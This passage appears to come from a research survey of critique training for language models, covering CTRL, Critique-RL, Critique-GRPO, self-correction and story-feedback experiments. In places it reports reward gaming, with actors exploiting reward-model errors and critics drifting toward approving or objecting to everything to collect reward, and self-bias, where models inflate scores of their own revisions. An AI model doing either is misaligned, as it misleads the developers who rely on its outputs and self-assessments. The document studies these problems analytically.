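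Motwani and colleagues also prove that, for two drafts, the gap equals the average difference in quality between the drafts multiplied by the judge's skill at ranking them. Skill is measured relative to chance, with more weight on pairs that differ more. Under the normal assumptions above, the average difference is 1.13σ and the skill is ρ/2, which gives the same gain as the selection formula for n = 2. The gap falls to zero if the drafts become equally good or the judge can no longer tell which is better, and it becomes negative if the judge tends to favor the worse draft. As long as the gap is positive, a small enough training step that rewards the drafts the judge prefers should raise quality.

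They then trained a model with a frozen copy of itself as the only judge. The judge compared stories on 13 written criteria, which the researchers introduced one at a time. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The training used no written critiques, but the result is a serious problem for the premise that the signal must be independent, because the judge and the writer were the same model at the start of training.

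The training still relied on some outside help, because the researchers supplied the criteria. When they used a fixed rubric with absolute scores instead, the reward kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving. In another test, they trained models on a single criterion, and overall quality peaked at around 100 steps and then declined, so they added a new criterion every 100 steps. They could not have detected the decline from the reward, which was still rising. A model can apparently judge its own work for a while, but developers need other evidence to know for how long.

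### Whether a flaw in a story is easier to check than the story

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a reason to expect critiques to help even when people can't judge an answer. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P.

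Saunders and colleagues compare a person to a computer with limited time, and a model to one without limits. If people train the model by demonstration, it learns to solve only problems that they can solve, which corresponds to P. If they evaluate its answers instead, it can learn to solve problems in NP. With critiques, people only need to check the flaw that the critic points out, rather than evaluate the whole answer. This corresponds to a still larger class, Σ₂ᴾ. A typical problem in this class is whether there is an answer to which nobody can make a valid objection.

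One of the test tasks was to put a list of words in alphabetical order. A critique could point out two neighboring words that are in the wrong order. A reader can check this with a single comparison, however long the list is, and a correct critique of this kind proves that the answer is wrong.

An experiment with people also gave some support for the idea. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Readers found this flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see a model's critiques, so people can evidently recognise flaws that they would otherwise have missed.

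Some critiques of stories resemble the alphabet example. If a critic points out a continuity error, a reader can check it by looking at only two passages. But checking whether an ending is unearned requires reading the whole story, and readers may still disagree. In the summary task, people agreed with one another about 75% of the time when they compared critiques, and about as often when they compared the summaries themselves. If critiques were much easier to evaluate than answers, people should have agreed on them more often.

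One misplaced word makes an alphabetical list wrong, but a story can have many faults and still be good. A story can also be dull without containing any particular mistake, so an actor that learned only to avoid valid objections might write careful, lifeless fiction. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that when tastes differ, there may be no output that everyone would accept without criticism.

They also suggest that criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story. That seems right, but as the actor improves during training, the critic also has to be right about plots that are already decent and not find fault with good ones.

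Motwani and colleagues give another reason to expect a gap in fiction, one that doesn't depend on finding flaws. A writer has to search an enormous number of possible stories for one that is both good and new, while a judge only has to assess the stories it receives. The argument is more convincing for quality than for novelty, because a judge must know many other stories to recognise an unoriginal plot.

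Complexity theory can't settle whether a particular model has a gap. Sudoku in its general form is a standard example of a puzzle that is harder to solve than to check, yet most of the models that Song and colleagues tested had no real gap on it. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap on stating facts, which doesn't require searching for a solution. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model has a gap on stories.

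### Human preferences as an independent signal

People can read two stories and say which they prefer, and their judgment is independent of the critic. This is an obvious objection to the premise that open-ended tasks have no independent signal. Developers have trained models on human preferences for years, and they can also use those preferences to choose between a draft and its revision.

These preferences are also fairly predictable. Fein and colleagues reached 78% accuracy on forum votes. If that accuracy held for random pairs of drafts, and if popularity were the same as quality, it would correspond to a ρ of about 0.77. Both assumptions are generous, but even a much lower correlation would make selection worthwhile.

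Defenders of the premise can reply that people are too slow to judge every output during training. Developers therefore rely on reward models, and the actor may learn to exploit those models' errors instead of writing better stories.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek's researchers used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. They considered scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. Motwani and colleagues have since reported improvement in fiction beyond 1,000 steps, though with a much smaller model.

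The objection refutes the premise as stated, because readers do provide an independent signal. A narrower premise is easier to defend, namely that open-ended tasks lack a signal that is practical to apply to every output and stays accurate however hard the actor is trained against it. This supports the weaker conclusion that critique training can improve fiction, but how much and for how long depends on how well the available judges track what readers value, particularly among the outputs those judges rate highest.

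## Critique training where answers can be checked

Mathematics and programming are good domains for testing what an answer key contributes to critique training, because researchers can supply the key at one step and withhold it at another.

### Learning to critique instead of to imitate

In critique fine-tuning, a method from Wang and colleagues, a model learns to criticise answers that may be wrong. This method makes the least use of the answer key. The trained model answers new questions directly, without writing critiques.

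The training data were 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, ending with a verdict of right or wrong. For example, one answer stated that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and the critique corrected this to meiosis. No verifier checked the critiques. When Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of them, they found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one case, GPT-4o approved a wrong solution to a quadratic equation and invented a multiplication to justify it.

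Wang and colleagues compared this method with imitation of three sets of answers: the original answers, those GPT-4o had judged correct, and answers GPT-4o wrote. On six mathematics benchmarks, training on critiques beat the best imitation result by an average of 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B, 6.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 10.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% after learning from GPT-4o's critiques and 50.4% after learning from its answers. GPT-4o was the teacher in both cases, so a strong teacher doesn't explain the difference. The length of the critiques doesn't explain it either, since training on shorter ones still gave 55.2%.

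The quality of the critic did matter. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the average was 52.0%, only slightly better than imitating GPT-4o's answers. Wang and colleagues also made limited use of an answer key, choosing the best version of each model with 500 problems from MATH, one of the six benchmarks. This may have inflated the scores, but they did the same for the imitation baselines.

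When other researchers tried the method, its advantage was much smaller with one model and disappeared with another. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% after critique fine-tuning and 33.0% after imitating worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The newer Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% after critique fine-tuning and 56.3% after imitation. Critiques may offer less of an advantage when developers have excellent solutions to imitate.

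*Critique-Coder* (2025) adds checkable answers to this approach by rewarding a model for critiques that correctly judge whether a program works. A model trained with a mix of this exercise and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model practised judging programs but was tested on writing them.

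Critique fine-tuning also raised a score that doesn't depend on an answer key. On MT-Bench, where a language model rates answers to general requests out of ten, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 4.79 to 6.49, while the best imitation baseline reached 5.41. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, critique fine-tuning barely beat the best imitation baseline, 33.5% to 32.8%. The trained model may have become better at general conversation, or it may have picked up habits from GPT-4o's critiques that a model judge rates highly. MT-Bench includes mathematics and programming as well as writing, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well the model writes fiction.

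### Rewarding a critic when the revision works

In programming, researchers can reward a critic by testing the code that results from its advice. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with CTRL, a method that trains the critic but not the model that writes the code. They used 18,820 programming problems with unit tests.

CTRL trains a critic in two stages, both of which use the tests. In the first, a model sees how the actor's program performed on the tests and writes a critique. The critic learns to write the same critique without seeing the test results, so it has to infer the program's faults from the code. In the second stage, the critic writes several critiques of a program, and the actor revises the program separately for each one. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise,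 and training compares each reward with the group's average. If all the revisions pass or all of them fail, the critic learns nothing from that problem.

The table gives results on CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult competition problems. Qwen2.5-Coder was always the actor, and Xie and colleagues also trained it as a critic. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Feedback on the first program | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Final pass rate |
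|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Critique by the untrained model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Test results without a critique | 2.42 | 1.33 | 8.97 |
| Critique by the untrained model, which sees the test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |
| CTRL critic after the first stage | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL critic after both stages | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

After the first stage, the critic led to more repairs than the untrained model, but it also broke more working programs, so the pass rate was no better. Reinforcement learning corrected this, since a critique that ruins a working program gets no reward. The fully trained critic had no access to the tests, but it matched an untrained critic that could see the test results. Those results helped the actor much more when a critique explained what had gone wrong.

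Five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.24%. The critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger actor, from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. It did less well on LiveCodeBench, where one round with the trained critic took GPT-4o from 32.3% to 33.4%, while one round with the untrained critic took it to 35.4%. When Qwen2.5-Coder followed the trained critic's advice, 16.6% of its programs on that benchmark ran out of time, up from 10.5% without critique.

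### Why a successful revision is not enough

A critic can earn rewards for successful revisions without learning to recognise errors. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found this problem when they trained critics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They tried three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer was correct, and 0 otherwise
- the correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the draft
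- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It protected right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. This similarity is expected, because the two rewards differ only by the draft's score, which no critique can change. With the third reward, the critic became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but doing little to stop the actor from abandoning right ones.

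The incentives probably explain this behavior. If two-thirds of the drafts are right, a critic that approves everything earns the first reward about two-thirds of the time. A critic that correctly identifies an error earns nothing if the actor fails to fix it. Under the third reward, a repair is worth five times as much as a preserved answer, so objecting often earns more than approving. In all three cases, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

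A harder test shows how bad such critics can be at judging answers. Xi and colleagues used small critics to advise the much larger Qwen2.5-72B on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. The actor's first answers were right 21.4% of the time, so a critic's verdicts would have been right 21.4% of the time if it approved every answer and 78.6% if it rejected every answer. The verdicts of critics trained with two earlier methods, Retroformer and CTRL, were right 21.4% and 21.1% of the time. Xi and colleagues' own critic reached 46.6%, which is much better but still far worse than rejecting every answer.

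Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward whenever its verdict on the draft agrees with the answer key, whatever the actor does next. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is correct, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with one, while CTRL reached 53.9%. The critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. In a test with a smaller model, removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MATH and 3.2 on AQuA.

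Even this critic misjudged enough drafts to lower accuracy substantially. When Xi and colleagues used the answer key during testing to tell the system which drafts were wrong, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.1% on MATH and from 65.7% to 78.3% on AQuA. The AQuA gain is inflated, because ruling out one option of a multiple-choice question also makes guessing easier.

### Replacing the key with a reward model

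Critique-RL needs a standard for judging both the draft and the revision. News summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead. They trained the critic on 5,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and tested it on 1,000 others.

The critic commented on a summary, suggested improvements and gave it a score from 1 to 10. In the first stage, it earned more the closer its score was to the reward model's score, according to the formula

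reward = max(0, 1 − |critic's score − reward model's score| / δ)

δ is the largest error for which the critic still receives any reward. If δ were 4, a critic that scored a summary 6 when the reward model scored it 8 would receive a reward of 0.5. In the second stage, the critic also received the reward model's score for the revised summary as a reward.

On the reward model's original scale, summaries averaged 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 after revision with an untrained critic and 20.81 after revision with the trained one. The average error of the critic's own scores fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. Even without an answer key, training therefore raised the score it targeted. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so a critic that had learned to recommend whatever the reward model overrates would have produced the same kind of improvement. To find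 out whether the summaries were better, researchers would need human readers or at least a judge that had no part in the training.

### Adding critiques to reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues used critiques to train the actor with a method called Critique-GRPO. It extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The actor answers a question several times, receives critiques and revises its answers. The method then adds one revision, a correct one if possible, to the original answers for training. The actor learns to produce this revision from the question alone.

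Here the answer key determines the rewards, helps select the revision, and filters the critiques. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and had to write a new one whenever its verdict disagreed with the key.

Zhang and colleagues first examined questions that a model could not solve even after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When the researchers told the model only that its answer was wrong, it solved 7% of these questions. Giving it the correct answer as well made no difference, but step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o raised the share solved to 55%, although only 60% of those critiques were valid. The critiques could describe the right approach and even state the final answer, so the model may have benefited from GPT-4o's knowledge of mathematics as well as its diagnosis of the errors.

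They then trained models with each type of feedback. The table shows average accuracy on the eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO with rewards only | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| With revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| With revisions after "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| With revisions after step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

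With feedback that contained only a verdict, both models still achieved at least half of the improvement over GRPO. The verdict gave the actor no information beyond the reward, so this part of the improvement must have come from the rest of the procedure, in which the actor tries again and the answer key helps choose what it learns from. Detailed critiques added another 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B. Someone who compared only GRPO and training with detailed critiques would credit the critiques with the whole improvement.

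### Checkable tasks without the key

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often did worse after reviewing their own answers to reasoning problems. Some earlier studies had found improvements, but they had used the answer key, which someone who needs the model's answer wouldn't have, to decide when to stop revising. This kept the models from changing right answers.

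Later experiments with untrained critics produced similar results. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder criticise and revise its own programs five times, and its average pass rate on three benchmarks fell from 38.75% to 38.30%. The rate rose on CodeContests, where most of its first programs were wrong, and fell on the easier MBPP+, where 78% were right. On MBPP+, the model fixed 3.8% of the programs and broke 5.6%.

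Training a model to write critiques doesn't necessarily enable it to correct itself. Wang and colleagues asked their critique-trained model to check its own solutions, either within a single response or in a separate step that allowed up to eight attempts. With the same amount of randomness in the model's output, checking lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points in ten of twelve comparisons with answering directly. In the other two, both on the Minerva-Math benchmark, it raised accuracy by 0.2 and 0.5 points.

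One problem was to count the possible pairs of one bowl and one glass, given four bowls and four glasses in matching colors. It included a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example. The model once answered that there was only one pairing and marked this answer correct. Another time it correctly calculated 4 × 4 = 16 but then marked its solution wrong, on the mistaken grounds that the solution assumed the colors had to match. Training the model to critique answers had made it much better at mathematics, but its verdicts were still too inconsistent to improve its own work.

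The main change since 2023 is that developers now train models specifically to correct answers. CTRL and Critique-RL use an answer key during training but don't need one afterwards. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to teach a single model to revise its own answers. When Xi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, it scored 56.5% with SCoRe and 49.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2023 result is therefore better evidence about prompting models that weren't trained to correct answers than about the limits of self-correction.

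In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues withheld the answer key during training and had Qwen3-8B criticise and evaluate its own answers. It averaged 66.1% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 63.8% for GRPO with the key. When the model could consult the correct answers while writing its critiques, it averaged 68.1%.

In these figures, the answer key seems to have added about two points to the average, but most of that difference comes from five questions. Two of the eight benchmarks, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, have only 40 and 30 questions, yet they count as much in the average as benchmarks with hundreds. The model that could consult the answers solved three more AMC questions and two more AIME questions. Zhang and colleagues also reported the best result from each training run, so an answer key may still have helped them decide when to stop. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the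 strong claim that a model cannot learn anything from its own critiques unless somebody checks them.

### An early result that points the other way

In one of the first experiments with self-revision, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found that Self-Refine, which used no answer key, brought its largest gains on tasks where a person or model chose the better output, such as writing replies in a conversation, and hardly any in mathematics. This suggests that critiques don't help only where answers can be checked.

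Part of this contrast is probably real. The critic usually missed mistakes in the mathematics and approved the solution, so there was nothing to revise. Almost any reply in a conversation can be improved, and a needless change seldom ruins it. In the formula for the expected change in quality, p is close to 1 for the replies and h is small. Training can also reduce the weakness in mathematics. When Xi and colleagues trained a small model for Self-Refine, using the key to filter the critiques, two rounds of revision reached 72.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 66.0% without a critic.

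But the choice of measure makes the contrast look larger than it is. Suppose revision makes each of 100 answers slightly clearer and corrects one wrong answer. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but a judge who values clarity might prefer the revision in nearly all 100 cases. Preference rates measure how often the judge thinks a text has improved, not by how much. If every revision raises quality by d, and the judge's error in comparing two texts is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the judge prefers the revision with probability Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 84% when d equals s and 98% when d is twice s. If the judge is precise, s is small, so even a trivial improvement can win almost every comparison.

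In one Self-Refine task, much of the apparent benefit of critique came from telling the model more clearly what to do. The task was to write a text that included a long list of given concepts, and Huang and colleagues pointed out that the critique prompt stated this requirement more clearly than the first-draft prompt. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model's drafts were better than Self-Refine's revisions, and further self-correction made them worse.

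A model that scores its own revisions introduces a further distortion. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured *self-bias*, the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds a score from an independent measure of quality. Suppose a draft deserves 60 out of 100 and the model gives it 65. If the revision deserves 61 and the model gives it 75, self-bias has grown from 5 points to 14, and the model's score has risen by 10 points for a real improvement of 1.

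Xu and colleagues found self-bias in all six models they tested, on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics, and repeated self-refinement increased it. The revisions became more fluent and easier to understand, but the scores the models gave them overstated the improvement. Larger models and accurate feedback from outside reduced the bias. In mathematics, a researcher can catch an inflated score immediately by checking the answer key, but a researcher who relies on the model's own opinion of a dialogue or story would record the inflated score as progress.

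Self-bias cannot account for all of Self-Refine's gains on open-ended tasks. Madaan and colleagues asked people to compare some of the outputs without telling them which were revisions, and these reviewers often preferred the revised versions. But GPT-4 made many of the other comparisons, and it was also one of the models that wrote and revised the texts.

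## Why useful critiques of creative writing are hard to produce

A critique is useful only if it leads to a better revision than the actor would have produced without it. Readers may prefer a revision even if the critique didn't help, because a model often writes a better text on a second attempt anyway. To be useful, a critique has to identify a real flaw that matters more than the others in the text. It also has to be specific, the actor has to be able to act on it, and the change has to improve what the critique was about.

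A critique can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Take this invented paragraph from a story:

> Marta found her father's letters in a biscuit tin. She read them all, and by morning she had forgiven him. She put the lid back on the tin, put the tin back on the shelf and drove to the coast to tell him so.

Suppose that three critics comment on it:

- "Put" appears twice in the last sentence. Change one of them to "returned".
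- The forgiveness is unearned, because the story has never made the father's absence felt. Let the estrangement shape the whole story, so that the letters overturn what Marta and the reader believed.
- The letters change Marta's mind, but the reader never sees a word of them. Include one detail that surprises her, and cut the statement that she had forgiven him.

The comment about "put" is true and any actor could follow it, but the paragraph would be no better. The comment about the estrangement may be the best diagnosis of the three, and a novelist could spend a month on it. An actor with one attempt would have to invent a family history, work it into earlier scenes and keep it consistent. It might well add a sentence about a lonely childhood and leave the rest alone. The comment about the letters addresses much the same problem on a scale the actor can manage:

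> Marta found her father's letters in a biscuit tin. Every one of them asked whether her cough was better. She put the lid back on the tin, put the tin back on the shelf and drove to the coast.

In the earlier formula for the expected change in quality, fixing the repeated "put" brings almost no gain (low g), and the advice about the estrangement is unlikely to lead to a successful fix (low r).

### Finding the flaw that matters

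Stories don't come with a list of their flaws, but researchers can plant a flaw so that they know what a critique should find. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) did this with 326 very short stories. They made three damaged versions of each, one by swapping two neighboring sentences, one by deleting a sentence, and one by translating the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph, and the next sentence is "They obliged." Deleting the sentence about the stranger leaves nobody for "they" to refer to. The repeated translation turned "They obliged" into "You hesitated".

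Eight models wrote feedback on the original and damaged stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.83 for making suggestions that would improve the story, 0.76 for addressing its biggest issue and 0.59 for fixing the planted flaw. No other model scored higher on any of these measures. Across all eight models, feedback averaged 0.58 for fixing the damage from translation, but only 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. A reader can spot an odd phrase from a single sentence but has to follow the story to notice a missing event.

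The models were also poor at recognising stories that needed no work. They could call a text perfect, and GPT-4 did so about a quarter of the time. Only 40% of the stories it called perfect were undamaged, compared with the 25% expected from picking stories at random.

Telling the models to find the one problem in the text lowered their average score for addressing the biggest issue to 0.44, from 0.54 when the prompt simply asked for one sentence of feedback. The average rose to 0.72 when they wrote a list and had a set of possible flaws to consider. A list has more chances to include the biggest issue, but an actor that receives it still has to work out which item that is.

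These models are old, and current ones would probably find more of the planted flaws. But people also often disagreed about whether feedback addressed the biggest issue, and a better model would not change that. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.33 for this question and 0.61 for whether a comment was specific to the story.

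In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) used the ratings from Rashkin and colleagues to train critics. They first trained three reward models to predict whether people would say feedback addressed the biggest issue, was specific to the story, and would improve the story if followed. The predictions' correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for improvement and 0.54 for the biggest issue. They then trained Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, to write feedback that got a high average score from the three reward models.

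Five people with experience of writing or editing rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Critic | Addresses the biggest issue | Specific | Would improve the story | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma before this training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, rewarded for all three qualities | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, rewarded only for improvement | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

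Training on all three rewards raised the reward model's score for addressing the biggest issue from about 0.67 to between 0.83 and 0.93, depending on the collection of stories. The score was meant to track this quality, but the human rating for it barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. The rating could have risen further, since the critic rewarded only for improvement reached 4.45.

The raters' overall verdicts followed their ratings for improvement most closely and those for specificity least. Specificity may still matter, but nearly all of Gemma's feedback was specific, so it could do little to separate good feedback from bad. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that the most critical issue in a story depends on what its author wants, and that their critic learned the consensus of the people who supplied the ratings. Nobody revised a story in their experiment, so the raters could only predict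 whether the feedback would lead to improvement.

### Advice the actor can carry out

Kim and colleagues tested revisions using 1,000 requests from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. They kept the draft and the actor the same and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. A judge model rated the critiques and, separately, how fully the actor followed them. The judge rated the larger critic's critiques higher in all five comparisons, but the actor followed them less fully in two and about as fully in the other three.

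They conclude that a larger critic does not reliably give an actor more useful feedback. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, since revisions scored higher with the larger critic in all five comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Those gains are small, but so are most of the differences between critics in their later experiments.

Replacing the actor made a bigger difference. With the draft and critique fixed, a larger actor's revisions scored 3.1 to 5.6 points higher than a smaller one's. Larger actors would write better revisions even without a critique, but they also followed the advice more fully, by 1.0 to 1.8 points out of ten.

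One request was for a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and the conflict. An 8-billion-parameter critic recommended adding a former rival and an ending that showed how the hero's journey affected other people. The actor added the rival and had villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace. A critic four times as large recommended coordinating the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The actor adopted a few symbols and improved one exchange, but never connected the rival to the climax. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but gave the actor only 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's simpler advice.

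The result was similar for a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The larger critic recommended new line lengths, a progression through the seasons and a quiet ending. The revision ran to 17 lines, kept several of the clichés the critic had flagged and ended with another grand statement about the cosmos. Kim and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so the cases don't show how common it is. The actor also had only one attempt, whereas a human writer would work through such advice over several drafts.

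### How much of the improvement comes from the critique

Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback, to separate the effect of a critique from the effect of a second attempt. The unrevised drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench.

| Feedback the actor received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
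| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, without further training | +1.49 |
| Critique by a critic rewarded for well-rated critiques | +1.90 |
| Critique by a critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the largest gain would have come from a second attempt alone. General advice added almost nothing more, and critiques of other texts made the results somewhat worse, so the content of a critique matters. But critiques from gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times the size of the trained critics, improved scores by only half a point over no critique.

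These figures are averages over many kinds of writing. WritingBench also includes requests for a report on quantum computing and a comparison of two pairs of earphones, and a critic of either can point to missing facts. The gain on stories alone could be smaller.

For the reward described earlier, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), a judge reads the critique, the draft and the revision. The judge is prompted to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. A reward for better revisions lacks this safeguard, and a reward for well-rated critiques would credit the demand to redesign the martial-arts story.

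Kim and colleagues then trained the critic and the actor in turn for three rounds. In each round, they trained the critic on 2,000 requests with the current version of the actor, then trained the actor with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which a judge, without seeing the critique, had preferred the revision to the draft. The actor's score for answers written in one attempt, without a critique, rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

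Most of this improvement did not depend on the new reward. An actor trained on revisions that followed gpt-oss-120B's critiques scored 75.41, which accounts for 70% of the total gain. A critic trained once with TAIScore raised the score to 75.96, and training the actor and critic in turn added the last 0.76 points. Kim and colleagues don't report results for an actor trained on revisions made without critiques, so part of the gain to 75.41 may come from the judge's selection of good revisions. Their margins of error are only about 0.1 points, but they are based on three sets of answers by the same trained model and don't include variation between training runs.

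A critic also had to suit its actor. Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 and 75.08 when trained with critics that had been trained for two smaller actors, both below its score with the untrained gpt-oss-120B as the critic.

Three university students compared answers to 50 of the requests without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with the TAIScore critic on 42 requests and the original model on 3, with 5 ties. They preferred the same actor to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7. The actor from the three-round procedure beat the one trained with a fixed TAIScore critic by 36 to 5. These results are good evidence that people could see the improvement, but not of how large it was. The students were not experienced editors, and the 50 requests were a random sample of WritingBench rather than a set of story requests.

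Everything before the human comparison relied on model judges. gpt-oss-120B both supplied the critic's reward and selected the revisions for training. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions. When both judges preferred one of two candidates, they agreed 77.9% of the time. So the reward doesn't reflect only one model's preferences, but two models can share preferences that readers don't. The students judged only the final answers, so nobody established whether the critiques identified real weaknesses. The critic may have learned to diagnose bad writing, or to suggest easy changes that tend to please a judge.

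### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can help only with flaws it can put into words. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave people up to eight model-written critiques to help them find flaws in summaries. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws, most of them minor. They found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help. They don't seem to have accepted whatever the model suggested. The writers of some deliberately misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

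Saunders and colleagues also found that the models detected flaws they did not describe. They had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued both summaries, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious one. The model's ratings led to better choices than its critiques did, and the difference was about the same for larger models. For reading comprehension and addition problems, however, the critiques led to better choices.

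A rating can be correct without being based on any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that a model may recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor. Similarly, a judge might correctly give a low score to a story that reads like a beginner's work but be unable to say what the author should change.

These were models from 2022, but newer ones still have trouble putting some qualities into words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested 1,270 criteria for judging stories, jokes, news pages and other texts. One model labeled texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model was given only the texts and labels, and wrote an instruction that would produce those labels. The researchers applied the original criterion and the new instruction to new texts and measured how well the labels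 matched. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

They repeated this with 14 models of different sizes. For 321 criteria, the transfer worked about as well as it did for the simple rules. Many of these concern local patterns, such as the setup and punchline of a joke. For another 884, including the coherence of a story's invented world, results were still improving with the most capable models. Results for the remaining 65 levelled off lower. Many of these, such as comic voice, depend on who wrote a text and for whom. Examples barely helped, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 also fell short on all 65.

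People agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the criteria that levelled off. Human agreement provides a standard for these criteria, but the models could not convey it to one another. It is only a forecast that the 884 improving criteria will keep improving, since nobody knows where their curves will end. The experiment tested general instructions, whereas a critique can point to a specific line and suggest a replacement. If Isenberg was right that critics direct attention rather than apply rules, a critique might convey a comic voice that no instruction captures.

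### Judging the critiques

Developers who want to train a critic need some way to tell good critiques from bad ones. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on nine tasks and found that they were worse at this where answers can't be checked. Their ratings of critiques had an average correlation with human ratings of only 0.03 for translations, summaries, conversations and similar answers, compared with 0.23 for mathematics and programming. Yet the models wrote better critiques of the answers that can't be checked, averaging 4.92 out of 10, compared with 3.19 for mathematics and programming.

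GPT-4 scored each critique out of 10 by comparing it with a reference that people had corrected. With these references, its ratings correlated at 0.63 with human ratings across all the tasks, so the scores are more trustworthy than the average model's ratings. Many of the 35 models were small, and none of the tasks was creative writing.

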